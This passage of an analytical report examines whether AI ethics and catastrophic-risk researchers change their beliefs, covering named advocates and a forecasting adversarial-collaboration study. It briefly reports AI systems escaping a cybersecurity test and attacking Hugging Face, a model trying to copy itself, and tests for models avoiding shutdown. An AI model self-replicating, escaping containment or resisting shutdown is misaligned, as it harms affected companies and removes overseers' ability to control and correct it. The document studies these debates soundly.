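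At the Stanford workshop, however, a talk about a method for training chatbots led the audience to ask whether a company has any right to choose values for the public. They reached this core dispute through a technical one, and had details that both sides could examine.

The two camps may clash least on topics where they don't have to make decisions together. Organisations can sign a letter about children or weapons for separate reasons and never discuss those reasons. But if ethics and catastrophic-risk researchers had to run an incident database with only one investigator, they would soon have to decide whether to look first into a welfare program that wrongly stopped 10,000 payments or a model that tried to copy itself and failed.

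## Whether either camp has changed its beliefs

Joint letters and good manners are poor evidence that the camps have learned from each other, because two people could run an incident database together for years without changing their opinions. Better evidence would be a named person or organisation that held one view, encountered evidence or an argument from the other camp, and afterwards said or did something that fits a different view. The change should also last at least a year.

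### Telling learning from other changes

When people change their views, the other camp may not be the reason. AI systems became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, and some attacked real companies, so people could become more worried without reading any safety research. Donors may reward one concern more than another. Campaigners may also borrow an ally's language while they need the ally. Borrowed language should vary with the audience, so a statement is stronger evidence of a changed belief when the speaker's own side doesn't want to hear it.

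Adding a concern doesn't change people's policy core beliefs unless it also changes how they rank the dangers. An organisation that once campaigned only on extinction and now also campaigns on chatbots may still have the same opinion about which danger comes first.

### Cases from the catastrophic-risk camp

The Future of Life Institute seems the most promising candidate for a change in beliefs. In July 2026 it published a policy paper on an AI Child Safety Act, alongside one on holding companies accountable for catastrophic harm. Its *Our work* warns of "concentrated control, unprecedented inequality, and disempowerment". Its recommendations for President Trump's AI Action Plan asked the government to protect workers from "job loss and replacement" as well as to guard against loss of control.

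The Future of Life Institute had already raised labour and power in its 2023 pause letter, though, where it asked whether people should "automate away all the jobs" and objected to leaving such decisions to technology executives. Child safety is a newer priority, but the institute is not known to have dismissed it before, and the evidence that made it urgent came largely from bereaved parents and their lawsuits. The institute still describes its purpose as steering technology "away from extreme large-scale risks". So it has added concerns without visibly changing how it ranks them, and coalition tactics explain the additions at least as well as learning does.

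Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's leaders, connects the two camps' concerns. In a talk described in the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human*, he said that companies were in a "race to replace" people, first at work and eventually in power. Ethics researchers would recognise the worry about labour, but Aguirre's argument still depends on superintelligence, which he expects to absorb power rather than distribute it. He could have reached this view from the catastrophic-risk camp's own ideas about control.

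In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, urges the movement to expand "beyond traditional AI safety" and work on issues including AI persuasion and the concentration of human power. Because he was addressing his own movement, he had little tactical reason to say this. However, his list also includes the welfare of AI systems and the governance of space, and the passage mentions neither discrimination nor the treatment of data workers. His 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* had already warned that a few people might use advanced AI to fix their values in place permanently, so his concern with power seems to have come from longtermist thought rather than from its critics.

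Others in the movement have noticed a broader change. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay on the same forum, describes wider recognition of threats "beyond the direct elimination of the human species" as a welcome change. This is an impression and can't show who persuaded whom.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which also grew out of effective altruism, says in *'Warning shots' for AI* that it has considered loss of control the world's most pressing problem since 2016. It treats the incidents of 2026 as confirmation.

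### Cases from the ethics camp

Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode in 2020 at 15, is the clearest example of someone changing which AI risks concern them most. Qureshi, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours, says that Encode began with "immediate societal harms from AI", such as those in criminal justice, but that Revanur is now particularly concerned about "existential-scale risks". In the interview, Revanur talks about finding ways to "build power for the cause of AI safety".

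Revanur has acted on the newer view for at least two years. CalMatters' *Sneha Revanur* records that she testified in April and June 2024 on SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic harms. This makes her case stronger than if it rested only on an interview with an organisation that shares her present concern.

The reason she changed her mind is less clear. Encode wrote a joint letter with the Future of Life Institute in October 2023, so she had contact with the other camp. But GPT-4 came out the same year, so we can't tell from the dates how much she was influenced by new allies and how much by new technology. Funding is another possible influence, since a youth group that moves towards catastrophic risk gains access to another set of donors. Her case passes the test for a lasting change and probably passes the test for learning from the other camp.

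People like Revanur also make it harder to measure what a camp believes. Someone who puts extinction first no longer belongs to the ethics camp under the definition used here. If the members most worried about extinction leave, the camp's average concern about it will fall, even though those who left have learned something.

Margaret Mitchell is a less certain case. In March 2023 she co-wrote the reply that accused the pause letter of "fearmongering and AI hype". Two years later, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) took a position that many safety researchers would share. According to All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*, they were concerned with software that makes its own plans to suit the circumstances. They argued that risks to people grow as people hand over control. In one respect their position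 is stricter than the pause letter's, which asked for a pause of only six months.

Mitchell could have held both views all along, because the letter called for a pause on the most powerful models, whereas she objects to a way of using them. Her paper cites work on autonomous weapons and a 1994 report on software agents, so she had sources for the argument outside the catastrophic-risk camp. Companies were also starting to sell AI agents at the time. In *‘Ethics precedes regulation’*, a 2026 interview with The Indian Express, she talked mainly about encryption and about medical systems that fail Black women more often. She has moved closer to the other camp on autonomy, or perhaps only made an existing view public, but her priorities don't seem to have changed.

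Meredith Whittaker signed the Pro-Human declaration, but that doesn't count as a change of belief, because signing didn't commit her to any view on extinction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's concessions to effective altruists on pandemics don't count either, because neither man is in the ethics camp.

Timnit Gebru's view has hardly changed from what she and her co-authors wrote in 2023. In October 2026, after she won a Right Livelihood Award, Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reported that she thought executives were marketing unreliable systems as superintelligent to avoid liability under existing laws. "What is actually happening is regulatory capture," she said.

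### One attack, two interpretations

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave both camps the same new evidence. 80,000 Hours considered it a warning about loss of control. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety engineering at OpenAI, thinks this focuses on the wrong problem. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames OpenAI for "sidelining very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the attack. She thinks it suits the company to attribute autonomy or intent to its models, because this excuses its negligence and makes its products seem powerful.

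Common Dreams reported a similar objection, that words such as "rogue" stop people from distinguishing autonomy from a faulty reward function (the score a system learns to maximise). In the same article, David Krueger, who founded a group opposed to the race to replace humanity, refused to praise OpenAI for disclosing the danger. He said he would celebrate when the company stopped putting his life at risk.

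The advocacy coalition framework predicts this reaction, since people interpret new information through their existing beliefs. But the two interpretations are partly compatible, because a company can be negligent about containing a system that is also hard to control. Neither side thinks OpenAI behaved well. They could argue productively about whether better engineering would have been enough, since that is a secondary question and both sides could examine the evidence.

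The attack changed some minds within the catastrophic-risk camp. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes how its writer found Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments "intellectually convincing" in 2022, but did little about them and remained sceptical deep down through four years of reading, until the attack. When a critic becomes more worried after July 2026, the cause may likewise be the attack rather than the other camp's arguments, so researchers should be slow to give that camp credit.

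### Eight weeks of civil disagreement

Individual cases can't show what would have happened without the hostility. One experiment gives a better idea, although the ethics camp took no part in it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with money from Open Philanthropy.

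The institute recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. All 22 estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

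Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a private forum and met opponents for one-to-one calls every two weeks, in which each person had to summarise the other's position. Moderators led about 35 of these calls and stepped in a few times when written discussions became combative. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

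| Estimated probability of catastrophe | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Range | 0.0000001–3% | 0.0001–2% | 4–65% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the medians fell from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. Almost all of that came from the concerned group, in which six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown had come to seem more likely. Only one gave a reason that sounds like an opponent's argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. The sceptics' median rose slightly, towards the concerned group's, but their mean fell.

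### Why they still disagreed

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. They and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5.

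Their example of an unusually informative question explains why the effect is so small. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some alarming discovery by 2030. The discovery would raise her estimate to 3.37%, and its absence would lower it to 0.41%. These numbers have to average out to her present view:

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%.

So even if the discovery happened, her estimate would still be below the lowest one with which anybody in the concerned group started.

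The groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming but disagreed about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

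Different assumptions underlay these disagreements. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous capabilities demonstrated. The attack on Hugging Face was arguably such a demonstration, so asking the same 22 people for new estimates would be useful and easy.

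Readers disagreed about what the lack of persuasion meant. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one suggested that the concerned group relied on theory because it was predicting a break with history, so precedent favoured the sceptics. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but said a complicated argument is probably not good enough if it can't persuade people chosen for their record of accurate prediction. Both points are reasonable, but the reply overlooks that superforecasters earned their record mostly on questions that resolved within a couple of years. Nobody knows how well that skill carries over to forecasts about 2100.

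Some sceptics disagreed with the concerned group less about policy than about the probability of catastrophe. One said that a 1% risk was a high risk. Another saw no reason to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, since both were "too damn high". Settling the probability would have changed little about what these sceptics wanted governments to do.

### Later studies and surveys

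The institute's team published a journal version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025 and has also started a standing panel of experts, described in *Introducing LEAP*. Questioning the same people repeatedly could show when they change their minds. To compare the two AI camps, the panel would need enough ethics researchers and a record of which harms each member puts first.

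Adversarial collaborations on other subjects change beliefs more, at least in the participants' own opinion. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars reported that they or their opponent had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% thought it was complicated. Scholars rarely abandoned their original theory, but many came to see where each one applied. That may be a more realistic hope for the AI camps than one side converting the other.

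People change their beliefs more readily when they haven't thought about the subject before. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event that included a talk and a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% in one evening. The more familiar people already were with the subject, the less their estimates changed (a correlation of −0.38). The audience had chosen to attend, and a survey taken straight after a talk can't show whether the new opinions lasted. Still, members of the two camps know their own subject about as well as anyone can, so they should be the hardest to persuade.

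In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate the same nine statements. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. About 10% of those Field contacted replied.

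There was more common ground than those averages suggest. Across the whole sample, 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least

43% + 77% − 100% = 20%

agreed with both statements. An expert can find the warnings exaggerated and still want somebody to work on the problem.

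Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about concepts from safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that safety researchers should begin by explaining their concepts. But worried people have more reason to learn these concepts, so their concern could have come before their knowledge. And the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration understood the arguments well and still rejected them.

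The survey had no separate category for ethics researchers, so it can't compare the camps directly. A fairer version would also test safety researchers on the ethics field's concepts, since each camp may be ignorant of the other's work.

### Whether hostility is the main obstacle

People who argued politely for two months about the probability of catastrophe did not move far towards each other, although they should have if hostility were the main reason for the lack of learning. This counts against the popular idea that the camps would agree if they were nicer to each other. It does not count against the moderate-conflict hypothesis, because the probability of catastrophe is a policy-core belief, and the hypothesis does not predict learning about those.

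The study doesn't show that hostility is harmless either. It had no hostile group for comparison, and opponents weren't asked to settle a narrower question, such as how to audit a model, on which civility might have made more difference. The institute also chose participants partly because they were collaborative. Gebru and Yudkowsky might never have agreed to the first call. Hostility may do most of its damage by making people unwilling to take part, while differences in core beliefs limit how far those who do take part can move.
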